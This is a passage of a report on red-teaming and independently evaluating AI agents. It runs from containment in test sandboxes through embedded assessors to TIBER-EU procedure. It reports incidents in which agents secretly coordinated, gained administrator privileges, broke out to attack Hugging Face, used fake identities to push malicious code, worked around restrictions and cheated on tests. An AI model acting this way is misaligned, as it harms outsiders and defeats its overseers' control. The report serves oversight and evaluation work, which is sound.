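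A simulated tool can give a realistic response that differs from the real tool's. If a language model simulates the invoice company's payment system, it may report that a payment went through when the real system would have refused it. The method can therefore show what the agent tries to do, but not whether the permissions would stop the agent.

Replays of ordinary use also contain few attacks. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, the paper behind the method, treats stress-testing in very unlikely situations as a separate purpose. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and recommends red-teaming for rarer failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a run of a million. The invoice company has far less to replay. If it replayed a month's 2,000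 invoices and the agent handled them all correctly, the true error rate could still be as high as one in 670 at 95% confidence, assuming independent errors.

Outsiders also lack access to real conversations, which are private. When OpenAI tried the method with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. A company that wants outsiders to test its agent realistically may therefore have to let them use some of its records.

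### Realistic access and the need for containment

Containment means keeping everything the red team and the tested agent do within the systems the organisation has agreed to put at risk, usually by using a sandbox. It conflicts with representativeness because real access makes a test both more informative and more dangerous. Using the real payment account would show whether the bank rejects a fraudulent payment, but if the bank doesn't reject it, the money is lost. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* warns that models become harder to evaluate safely as they become more capable.

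Three sets of incidents in 2026 showed how containment can fail. The most serious began inside OpenAI. According to the Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter, agents that OpenAI was training had begun communicating with each other without its knowledge, and some had gained administrator privileges on internal systems. OpenAI noticed on 4 July, when the agents' changes caused a service outage. It revoked the privileges, repaired the system, removed the agents' messaging platform and continued training. Within days, the agents had built another message board. They then reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

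METR, which conducted a brief outside investigation, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated and about 700 had joined the attack. According to the newsletter, the agents aimed to steal the answers to a test, but METR found that they mainly seemed to be trying to learn how OpenAI scored it. In both accounts, the agents found another route after OpenAI had closed the one it knew about.

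AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking test that staff ran 122 times with seven models. To measure the models' full ability, staff switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and gave the agents internet access, so the agents did not need to break out. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the person reviewing it. The reviewer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

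Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The runs were not independent trials, because one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The open connection therefore compromised the measurement as well as endangering outsiders.

The third case involved many smaller events. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

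### What the testers changed

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident and announced three changes in August. It had made them by 1 October, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its evaluations, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The table compares the conditions in July with the changes AISI announced.

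| | In July | AISI's change |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | On by default in cyber tests, so that agents had what a human attacker would have | Detailed limits on network connections, and staff have to justify any internet access |
| Live monitoring | General security monitoring, which noticed odd traffic after the event | Monitoring built for the test, which can flag or block an out-of-scope action as it happens |
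| Test design | Some instructions wrongly made the task look impossible without exceeding its scope | Designs assume that a model may exceed its task, and staff check that the intended solution works |

The agents in the AISI incident used a connection that staff had left open for downloading tools. None had tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's internal systems, so a stronger sandbox wall would not have prevented the incident. AISI had considered the open connection an acceptable risk with earlier models and admits that it did not revisit that decision quickly enough. It also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because models trained to behave well had not clearly needed that instruction. AISI now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected (AISI, 2026).

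Australia's cyber security agency gives similar advice in *Securing AI testing environments*, published on 12 November 2026. The guidance is for organisations that test agents' hacking abilities or plan to use agents in cyber defence, especially when the agents can run code, hold credentials or reach a network, or when testers have reduced the model's safeguards. Its main recommendations are:

- Work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access.
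- Limit permissions, and issue short-lived credentials that operators can quickly revoke.
- Practise emergency shutdown, and make sure operators can isolate systems or stop a test.
- Repair weaknesses, and use lessons from incidents in later tests.

The agency also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. OpenAI's long-running model shows why, since it had a clear instruction about where to post its results and followed a different one. The guidance does not cover agents in everyday use, but all four recommendations would also suit a red-team exercise at the invoice company. Companies are probably most likely to skip practising the shutdown, because a faulty stop button can seem fine until someone needs to use it.

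Developers also tightened their own procedures. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described an automatic check for agents that aggressively probe their test environment, try to leave it or unexpectedly gain internet access. The check blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI said it would review how it and outside testers agree on scope, internet access, isolation, monitoring and stop conditions, while preserving the value of rigorous independent tests.

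Such measures limit what testers can learn. A check that ends the task at the first suspicious action shows that the agent attempted it, but not whether the next control would have stopped it. Reuters reported on 31 August that Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models for several weeks, and Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI slowed its testing. Poor containment can therefore leave an organisation with less evidence about its models.

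### Agents that recognise a test

Tight containment can also give the agent clues that it is in a test. An invoice agent that finds forty suppliers, no mail older than a week and a bank that never responds has good reason to suspect a test. If it then behaves more carefully than usual, the test will overstate how safe it is. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models for deceptive behaviour, warned in May that such recognition could make safety assurance unreliable, including the assessments the EU's AI Act requires.

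In OpenAI's deployment study, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of simulated traffic as tests when asked to classify sessions. It gave the same label to almost 100% of the sessions from traditional evaluations, which consist mostly of invented examples. Realistic material therefore makes a model much less likely to recognise a test, but hiding a test from a capable agent is difficult. In April 2026, AISI put an agent built with the open-source software OpenClaw in a sandbox and tried to conceal where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed part of the institute's research history.

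Recognising a test can also make an agent behave worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that in simulated copies of AISI's July test, as in the original incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of a simulation, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. This does not fully excuse the model, because it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

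Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, but they disagree about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The newer models could be better trained or better at recognising tests, and the scores alone don't show which.

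For the invoice company, recognition of the test matters most for the controls that depend on the model's judgment, and hardly at all for the account limits. It can also affect human approval, because a finance employee who knows a red team is at work will probably read invoices more carefully than usual. That is a good reason not to tell the approvers the test dates.

### Whether an incident is better evidence

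An incident can seem more convincing than a red-team result because nobody staged it. Like a successful attack, it can disprove a claim that something cannot happen. It also shows how well people detect and respond to a real problem. AISI stopped its tests within an hour of the alert, but the agents' unauthorised activity had begun three days earlier.

Incidents are much weaker evidence about how often a control fails, because many conditions differ and there is no comparison group. AISI names several contributing causes, including the persistent agent, the faulty instructions and the open internet access, but the incident alone cannot show how much each mattered. In some runs, agents exceeded their task even with the instructions they needed to solve it as intended. The incidents came mainly from tests and from developers' internal use, often with safeguards switched off. AISI points out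 that the models in its test were not on sale in that configuration, and that there is no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. The incidents are therefore direct evidence about how developers and evaluators contained their agents, but only indirect evidence about an agent that a company buys and restricts.

The known incidents are also only the ones that somebody noticed. An outage led OpenAI to notice that its agents had administrator privileges. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a police website, one of the events in Anthropic's October report. The tip took two months to come to light, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

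Anthropic's search for earlier incidents shows that a review can miss incidents if it leaves out some transcripts. In July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cyber tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but Irregular, the testing contractor, confirms in its statement *Addressing Recent Incidents* that some of its environments had internet access by mistake. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts, but the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other case as serious.

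Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. Neither rate measures how likely an agent with an open connection is to misuse it, because Anthropic selected the first set for suspected internet access, and the second includes many transcripts in which the agent probably had no opportunity to do so. A red team can avoid this problem by deciding in advance what counts as an attempt and recording every one.

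A lack of incidents is even weaker evidence, as Herley's years of using a weak password without trouble showed. At the invoice company, a year without recorded fraud could also mean that nobody noticed the losses.

Incidents are most useful to a red team as a source of tests. OpenAI found that when its model improved on tests derived from real failures, it also behaved more safely in use. After its own incident, AISI built a simulation of supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that others rely on. It reported in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out such unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Researchers can repeat such a test, change one condition at a time and count the failures. But the test covers only failures similar to one that somebody has already noticed, so a red team still has to look for others.

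## What makes a red team independent

No red team can look for everything, so somebody has to decide what it will look for, and that person may hope it finds nothing. At the invoice company, the manager who bought the agent has promised savings by the end of the quarter. If that manager also picks the testers, sets their scope and edits their report, a clean result may reflect those choices more than how well the controls work.

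### The argument for outsiders

The usual argument for an independent red team is that a developer or owner benefits when its controls pass, which can bias what it chooses to test and report. On this view, a clean result from outsiders is better evidence because they don't have that interest.

The first premise is mostly true. A delay would cost the invoice company €20,000, and a late release costs an AI developer far more. But an owner who would bear the loss from weak controls also has a reason to want an honest test. The premise is strongest when the loss would fall on someone else, such as customers or a colleague of the manager who gets credit for the launch.

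The second premise can hold without anyone lying. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a risk report by Anthropic. In August, the public version stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR, which had read the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both wordings fit the estimate, but the public one sounds more reassuring.

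Bias of this kind makes a clean result weaker evidence that a system is good. Suppose red team A, which breaks 90% of bad systems and 10% of good ones, becomes friendlier to its client and now breaks only 50% of the bad ones. The likelihood ratio for a clean result rises from 1/9 to 5/9, or about 0.56. The invoice company needed a ratio of 0.4 or lower to switch the agent on, so a clean result is no longer enough. A successful attack reported by the friendly team would still be convincing, because the team had no wish to find it.

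The third premise is the weakest. An outside firm may want the next contract, which gives it a reason to please the client. If it also sells repairs, it gains from finding faults. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, makes a more careful version of the claim about the risk of losing control of AI in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra argues that outside scientists would suffer from a catastrophe as much as anyone, but have much less to gain than a company's employees from moving faster. This argument is about scientists in general, so it doesn't establish that any particular evaluator is free of other interests.

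### Seven parts of independence

Being outside the company is therefore only a rough sign of independence, which has several parts. A tester can have some without the others.

| Part | How the invoice company's testers could lack it |
|---|---|
| Money and equity | Their firm also sold the company its content filter |
| Personal ties | The lead tester is a close friend of the finance director |
| Choice of scope | The company rules out attacks on the finance staff |
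| Access | The testers see a demonstration copy without the real account limits |
| Control of the method | The company writes the 1,000 false invoices itself |
| Right to publish | The company edits the report before its bank sees it |
| Protection from dismissal or loss of access | The company can end the contract after the first successful attack |

Money and personal ties affect what testers want to find. Scope, access and method limit what they can find, and the right to publish determines who hears about the findings. The threat of losing the work can influence all of these, even if nobody mentions it.

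An employee on the company's own red team is not financially independent but may have excellent access, while a stranger on the internet has no financial ties to the company and chooses their own methods but may see only the agent's replies. If a report describes its testers only as "independent", readers can't tell whether the testers were free of financial ties, whether they chose their own methods, or how much access they had.

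### The agreements of late 2026

The largest AI developers have recently tried to give outside evaluators the kind of access insiders have. In a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded assessors "ongoing, employee-like access". Embedded assessors are outside evaluators who work inside a company with access to its internal systems. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September.

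Anthropic began first. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that it had started to give a METR team access to its internal tools and systems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received Anthropic equipment and a workspace. They can use the tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions before publication. It also uses the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, with less access and narrower rights to publish.

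This is much more than METR had a year earlier. For its 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR relied on existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. It could ask good questions but had to accept much of what Anthropic chose to show it.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each has its own subject and terms. Apollo and Transluce have published the most detail about their conditions, and the table compares these with METR's at Anthropic.

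| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks from Anthropic's models | Whether models work against their developer's controls, and whether anyone would notice | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Access | Close to that of the company's risk assessment team | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff | A handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts |
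| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| What the company may remove | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| What the assessor may disclose about removals | Whether Anthropic used its right, and whether findings depended on what it removed | How the removals affect the conclusions | Whether restrictions significantly affected the conclusions |

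Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats "meta-transparency", Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, as an essential part of the agreement. The right lets Apollo tell readers that evidence is missing, though it does not recover that evidence. OpenAI's earlier contracts did not guarantee assessors this right. According to excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the terms of the agreement were confidential and any publication required OpenAI's written approval.

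OpenAI gave METR a different mix of freedoms, with control over method but not sole control over scope. According to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR will first study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI and METR agreed on that run, and METR sets its own priorities and designs its own searches and experiments within it. They also have a preliminary agreement on a second stress test of OpenAI's monitoring, which is the part of the programme closest to red-teaming an agent's controls.

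Goodfire, by contrast, studies the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who plan to use its findings to improve safety. It will publish some of what it learns. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values being a separate company. But its owners might reasonably expect another offer, which would give them an interest in the relationship with OpenAI even if they hold no OpenAI shares.

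### Payment, conflicts and disputes

Evaluators have been strictest about payment. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that neither the nonprofit nor its staff will accept money for the pilot, though OpenAI covers computing costs, devices and a temporary workspace. METR has never accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses a significant quantity of free tokens, the units developers use to price access to their models.

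In 2025, OpenAI offered to pay all its outside assessors, some of whom declined, and promised that no payment would depend on the results. This removes the most direct conflict of interest, but a paid assessor may still hope for another contract, which OpenAI could withhold over unfavorable results without breaking its promise.

Anthropic says independent evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR's team comes closer to financial independence than to operational independence, because it works in Anthropic's offices, on Anthropic's equipment, with access that Anthropic grants. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. OpenAI also reviews and approves the people Transluce embeds, and can screen them for conflicts of interest, security and confidentiality. This check has a good purpose,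 but it gives OpenAI a say in who assesses it.

OpenAI also helped set the subject matter. In September, it published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay for repairs is normal in security work, because publishing an unfixed weakness helps attackers. Limiting assessors to a company's list of priorities is harder to defend, since an outside team is most useful where the company hasn't thought to look. Transluce can ask for more access as it works, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, so readers could at least see if the scope was narrow.

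If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, the dispute goes first to a contact at OpenAI, then to its executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Transluce can also approach the committee directly, and the committee will receive the full, unredacted report. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) describes the committee as an independent oversight committee of the board, chaired by Zico Kolter.

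The committee's independence depends on the board behind it. The campaign page *OpenAI Report Card* points out that nine of the Foundation's 11 board members also sit on the board of the for-profit company. Kolter, the committee's chair, is one of the two who don't, and is therefore a better judge of such disputes than most of the other members would be. But an appeal to the committee stays within OpenAI's structure, and nobody outside it can overrule the decision.

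### One evaluator under three sets of terms

METR published three reports between June and November 2026 with similar funding and staff but under different conditions, which makes them useful to compare.

In June, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR took no payment, chose its own tests and saw the model's raw reasoning. But it had signed a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the post. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and the review led to no changes in METR's conclusions or tone. The post included the unflattering finding that METR detected more cheating by this model than by any public model it had tested with the same software.

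The approval right therefore did not keep bad news out of this report, but it could have, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. Readers also can't tell from an approved post whether OpenAI would have approved a worse one. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, and it had earlier written in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it never meant to claim to have audited anything. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* also depended on approval, since each participating company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.

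The August investigation of the Hugging Face incident had other weaknesses. Two METR staff and a contractor for the research group Redwood Research wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI originally planned for them to spend two days on its premises, then invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data. The terms covered seven questions and the period from 7 to 13 July. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) states that an internal OpenAI team had seen an agent using a message board in late May. The agreed week therefore left out the period when staff could have caught the problem early. The investigators also could not ask whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

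The investigators also could not query the main model involved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and told them that its own researchers had no access. That may be true, but without access the investigators could not change one condition and rerun the model to see whether it still misbehaved.

The quantity of material also weakened the investigators' control of their method, because they relied on AI to read the transcripts. They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the incident. One AI analyst described an agent's use of stolen credentials without making clear that it was malicious and deceptive. A second AI analyst, asked to review the episode, suggested that the first may have overstated the concern. METR found no evidence that either analyst did this on purpose. But when a red team uses the client's model to judge the client's agents, the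 model's errors may favour the client even if everyone on the team is impartial.

Jasper Jackson and Celia Ford called the limits of the investigation "terrifying". Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, judged that it still produced far more than OpenAI's own account. Mowshowitz had read OpenAI's report a day earlier and found that it left the most important questions unanswered. The three outside investigators told the public more even though their scope was restricted and OpenAI had every record. This supports the premise that a developer's interests affect its reporting, though OpenAI may also have had legal and security reasons for saying less.

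The third report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), drew on much deeper access to examine how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR used its right to disclose the redactions and listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

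Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, because a detailed account of how a company speeds up its research would interest competitors, but the redactions still leave readers without the evidence. METR also reported that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Honest experts could therefore disagree about it, and a reader who sees only the conclusion can't judge who is right.

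Cotra argued in September that readers should have to trust evaluators' honesty but not their judgment on hard scientific questions. The Hugging Face report met that standard better than the November report did. Cotra, one of the Hugging Face report's three contributors, thinks a careful reader could interpret it about as well as its writers could. More access gave METR better evidence in October, but the public saw a smaller share of it. An owner who commissions a red team may face the same tradeoff, because letting testers see more secrets gives the owner more reasons to edit what they write.

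### The case for embedding

Apollo's four questions show why an evaluator might accept such terms. Apollo wants to know whether training rewards a model for subverting its developer's controls, whether tests can provoke subversion, whether any has occurred during the developer's internal use, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal it. An outsider with an ordinary account could make some progress on the second question, but the other three depend on training records, internal logs and monitoring systems that stay inside the company.

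METR reached a similar view in its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. The model misbehaved fairly openly, which METR found reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model misbehaves much less, it may have improved or learned to avoid detection. METR argues that evaluators need deep access to internal systems to tell which, because testing a finished model before release is not enough.

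The same holds for many of an agent's controls. A tester outside the invoice company can find out whether a false invoice leads to a payment, but needs access to the log, the alerts and the finance team to find out whether anyone noticed, or whether the payment failed because of a control or because the server was down.

Embedding also answers part of the objection that insiders know the system better. They usually do, and a red team without that knowledge may waste weeks on attacks that could never work. OpenAI's 2025 account of outside testing gives an example. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI ran expensive experiments to estimate the worst a malicious user could make them do. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat these experiments, so OpenAI asked them to review the method instead, and their comments on things it had missed led to changes. But the outsiders were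 reviewing experiments that OpenAI had chosen to run, so they could also have missed an important experiment that nobody had proposed.

A company can also share its knowledge with outsiders by giving them its documents and letting them question its engineers, but it can't make those engineers indifferent to the outcome. This argument holds only if the engineers are free to talk.

### What the critics say

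Critics think OpenAI's assessors are not free enough. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' scopes are very narrow and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. She considers these interviews important because employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Apollo may talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, but if anyone else approaches its team, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. No assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages.

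Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it (an "attestation" in the agreement) or Apollo verifies it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so. This rule helps keep rumors from being published, but it also means that an employee's warning about a weak control might reach the public only as a note that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

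OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees not already on the list. Its staff have also stressed that the assessors see some of its most sensitive tools and models. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because OpenAI ran them voluntarily, and considers all four assessors good choices, but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's promise in September. Transluce agrees about its own access, which it says is not comparable to an employee's. It plans a fuller assessment in early 2027. Broader terms for that assessment would suggest that the pilot was narrow out of caution, while the same scope would strengthen Mowshowitz's suspicion that OpenAI is retreating from the promise.

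Gyges (2026) raises a more basic objection to Anthropic's arrangement in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR is not a meaningful check at all. The reasons given correspond to different parts of independence.

Social ties between a red team and the company it tests can weaken the team's independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit. Embedding a red team in the company could make this worse, because people who share an office for months tend to become friends and may come to see the company's constraints as reasonable. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest. Disclosure helps readers decide how much to trust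 a report, but it doesn't remove the ties.

The second is money. Gyges points out that free tokens are worth money, and also traces a less direct financial link through Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI nonprofits whose own main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient helped fund the organisation METR split off from, and later a RAND programme that gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the RAND money to reach METR, but admits there is no proof.

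METR's reliance on companies' tokens is the weaker part of the case against its independence. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. The Hugging Face investigation used tokens with a list price of roughly $400,000, about 0.6% of that sum. METR surely uses far more tokens in total, and losing them would hurt its research, but it could probably survive without any one company's tokens.

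Gyges's strongest point is that METR could not replace the access a developer gives it. METR has worked with five large developers, so losing one would not close it down, but only Anthropic can give it access to Anthropic's internal workings, and Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced its terms, and the lack of a veto answers part of the criticism by protecting a report that METR has already written. Anthropic can still decline to invite METR back for the next one, and METR's staff know this while they write.

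Some evidence suggests that dependence has not silenced METR so far. It reported GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, published embarrassing details of the Hugging Face incident and told readers that Anthropic had removed most of its best evidence. OpenAI then signed another agreement with METR. A sceptic can reply that readers cannot tell from published criticism what an evaluator left out. Both points can be true. Publishing refused requests, as Transluce has promised to do, is useful because it makes at least one kind of pressure visible.

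Gyges's last objection is that there are too few evaluators. METR had about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic had thousands. Six people can't watch a whole company, but they can test a narrow claim, such as whether one monitoring system catches a stated kind of action. The objection is therefore much stronger against a general statement that a company is safe than against a specific finding. When Anthropic announced the arrangement, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that the evaluators' expertise and the repeatability of their tests matter as well as their access.

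### Protection for people inside

Employees who test their own company's systems risk losing their jobs as well as access to those systems. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The researchers disputed this.

In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Karl Koch (2026) treats the dismissals as evidence that self-policing is dangerous. Koch supports AI whistleblowers and so isn't neutral in the dispute, and the public record doesn't establish who is right about the reason for the dismissals. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* includes a section against retaliation, but such a rule can't resolve a disagreement between the company and an employee about why the employee was dismissed.

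The dispute affects embedded assessors whichever account is true. Other employees may now hesitate to tell an outsider about a weak control, particularly when it is unclear what would breach confidentiality. An assessor who hears no complaints can't tell whether the staff are satisfied or cautious. The right to interview employees is therefore much less useful unless they also have written guidance on what they may say.

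The invoice company needs much less than this. An outside firm can examine all of its controls in a few weeks, so the company can give full access without embedding anyone. It should avoid the firm that sold it the content filter, let the testers choose their own attacks, and agree to pay the full fee even if they succeed on the first day. It probably has no reason to publish the report. But if its bank or insurer will rely on the result, the testers should send the unedited report there directly, because otherwise the manager who promised the savings would decide what the bank or insurer reads.

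## How an independent exercise is run, from commission to retest

Even independent testers can produce a poor test if the company picks a convenient moment, warns its staff or ignores the findings. EU financial supervisors have written detailed rules to prevent this. The rules are for banks' computer systems in general, but much of the procedure would also suit a test of an AI agent.

The handbook for this kind of exercise is the European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), first published in 2018. TIBER stands for "threat intelligence-based ethical red teaming", meaning that testers attack a firm's live systems with the methods of the criminals most likely to target it. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required selected financial firms to undergo such a test at least every three years. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025)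 adds detailed requirements. Both are binding, and TIBER-EU explains how to meet them. The Bank of England has a comparable scheme, CBEST, and NIST's SP 800-53 also includes red-team exercises.

An EU test involves five groups:

- The *test manager* works for the supervising authority, checks that the bank follows the rules and approves the main documents.
- The *control team* is the small group of bank staff who know about the test and run it.
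- The *threat intelligence provider* is an outside firm that studies who might attack the bank, and how.
- The *testers*, or red team, carry out the attacks.
- The *defenders*, or blue team, protect the bank's systems and do not know that a test is under way.

The table shows who decides at each stage and what they record.

| Stage | Who decides | Main record |
|---|---|---|
| Commission | The authority notifies the bank, which appoints a control team lead | Project plan, secure channels, code name |
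| Scope | The bank's board and the authority both approve | Critical functions, supporting systems, targets, reasons for omissions |
| Choice of testers | The control team, unless the authority objects | CVs, certificates, references |
| Threat assessment | The control team lead picks scenarios; the authority approves the report | Likely attackers, exposed weak points, at least three scenarios |
| Attack plan | The control team and the authority both approve | Permitted and forbidden methods, expected routes, planned help |
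| Attack | The control team, with the authority's approval for changes of plan | Every action by the testers, weekly progress, help given |
| Reports | Testers and defenders each write one; the authority checks both | Successful and failed attacks, detections, causes |
| Repair | The bank proposes; the authority approves | Weaknesses, repairs, priorities, people responsible |
| Sign-off | The authority | Attestation that the test followed the rules |

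### Commission and scope

A compulsory test begins when the authority notifies the bank in writing. The bank then has three months to submit a project plan and six to settle the scope. The invoice company would receive no such notice, so the manager who promised savings could postpone the test until the agent was already in use, when bad results would be harder to act on.

To set the scope, the bank lists its critical functions and the systems that support them, and chooses at least one target, or "flag", for each system. For the invoice agent, a flag could be a payment to an account outside the supplier register. Under TIBER-EU, the bank has to justify each critical function it omits, because it could otherwise spoil the test by leaving out whatever it expects to fail.

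The scope restricts the testers' goals much more than their routes, since they may use the bank's whole IT infrastructure to reach a flag. The same freedom would help in a test of an agent. If the invoice company's testers could only send mail, they would not discover that a finance employee's weak password gives direct access to the payment account.

The contract still rules out some methods that real criminals use, such as blackmail, bribing employees and deliberately interrupting critical services. A clean result therefore provides no evidence about those attacks.

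Suppliers can also limit the test. The ECB recommends that banks' contracts with IT suppliers permit testing on the suppliers' infrastructure, and a company that rents its agent's model would need similar permission from the developer. Where a test might harm a supplier's other customers, DORA allows several financial firms to share one test of that supplier. Companies whose agents run on the same model could also share a test and split the cost, although each would still need to test its own permissions and approvals.

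### Who may carry out the attack

The regulation requires an outside red team to have a manager with at least five years' experience in penetration testing and red-teaming, and at least two more testers with two years each. Between them, they must have taken part in at least five earlier assignments. Their firm needs insurance that covers misconduct and negligence. The control team collects evidence that the testers meet these requirements, and cannot sign the contract if the authority finds that they do not. In exceptional circumstances, a bank may hire less qualified testers, but it has to reduce the resulting risks and record how it did so.

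A team could meet all these requirements without ever having attacked an AI agent, and teams that have attacked one may be hard to find. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) observes that the people who can carry out expert AI red-teaming at scale mostly work for AI labs. The paper gives no count, but if this is right, the most skilled testers often work for companies with an interest in the result. A record of attacks on similar agents would be a better guide to a team's skill than years in the profession.

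Some firms may use their own staff as testers, if the authority agrees. The ECB strongly prefers outsiders, because internal testers already know what the bank can detect and have grown used to its systems. DORA bars the largest banks, those the ECB classes as significant, from using internal testers. Other firms must hire outsiders for every third test, so a firm tested every three years could go nine years between external tests.

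### From likely attackers to an attack plan

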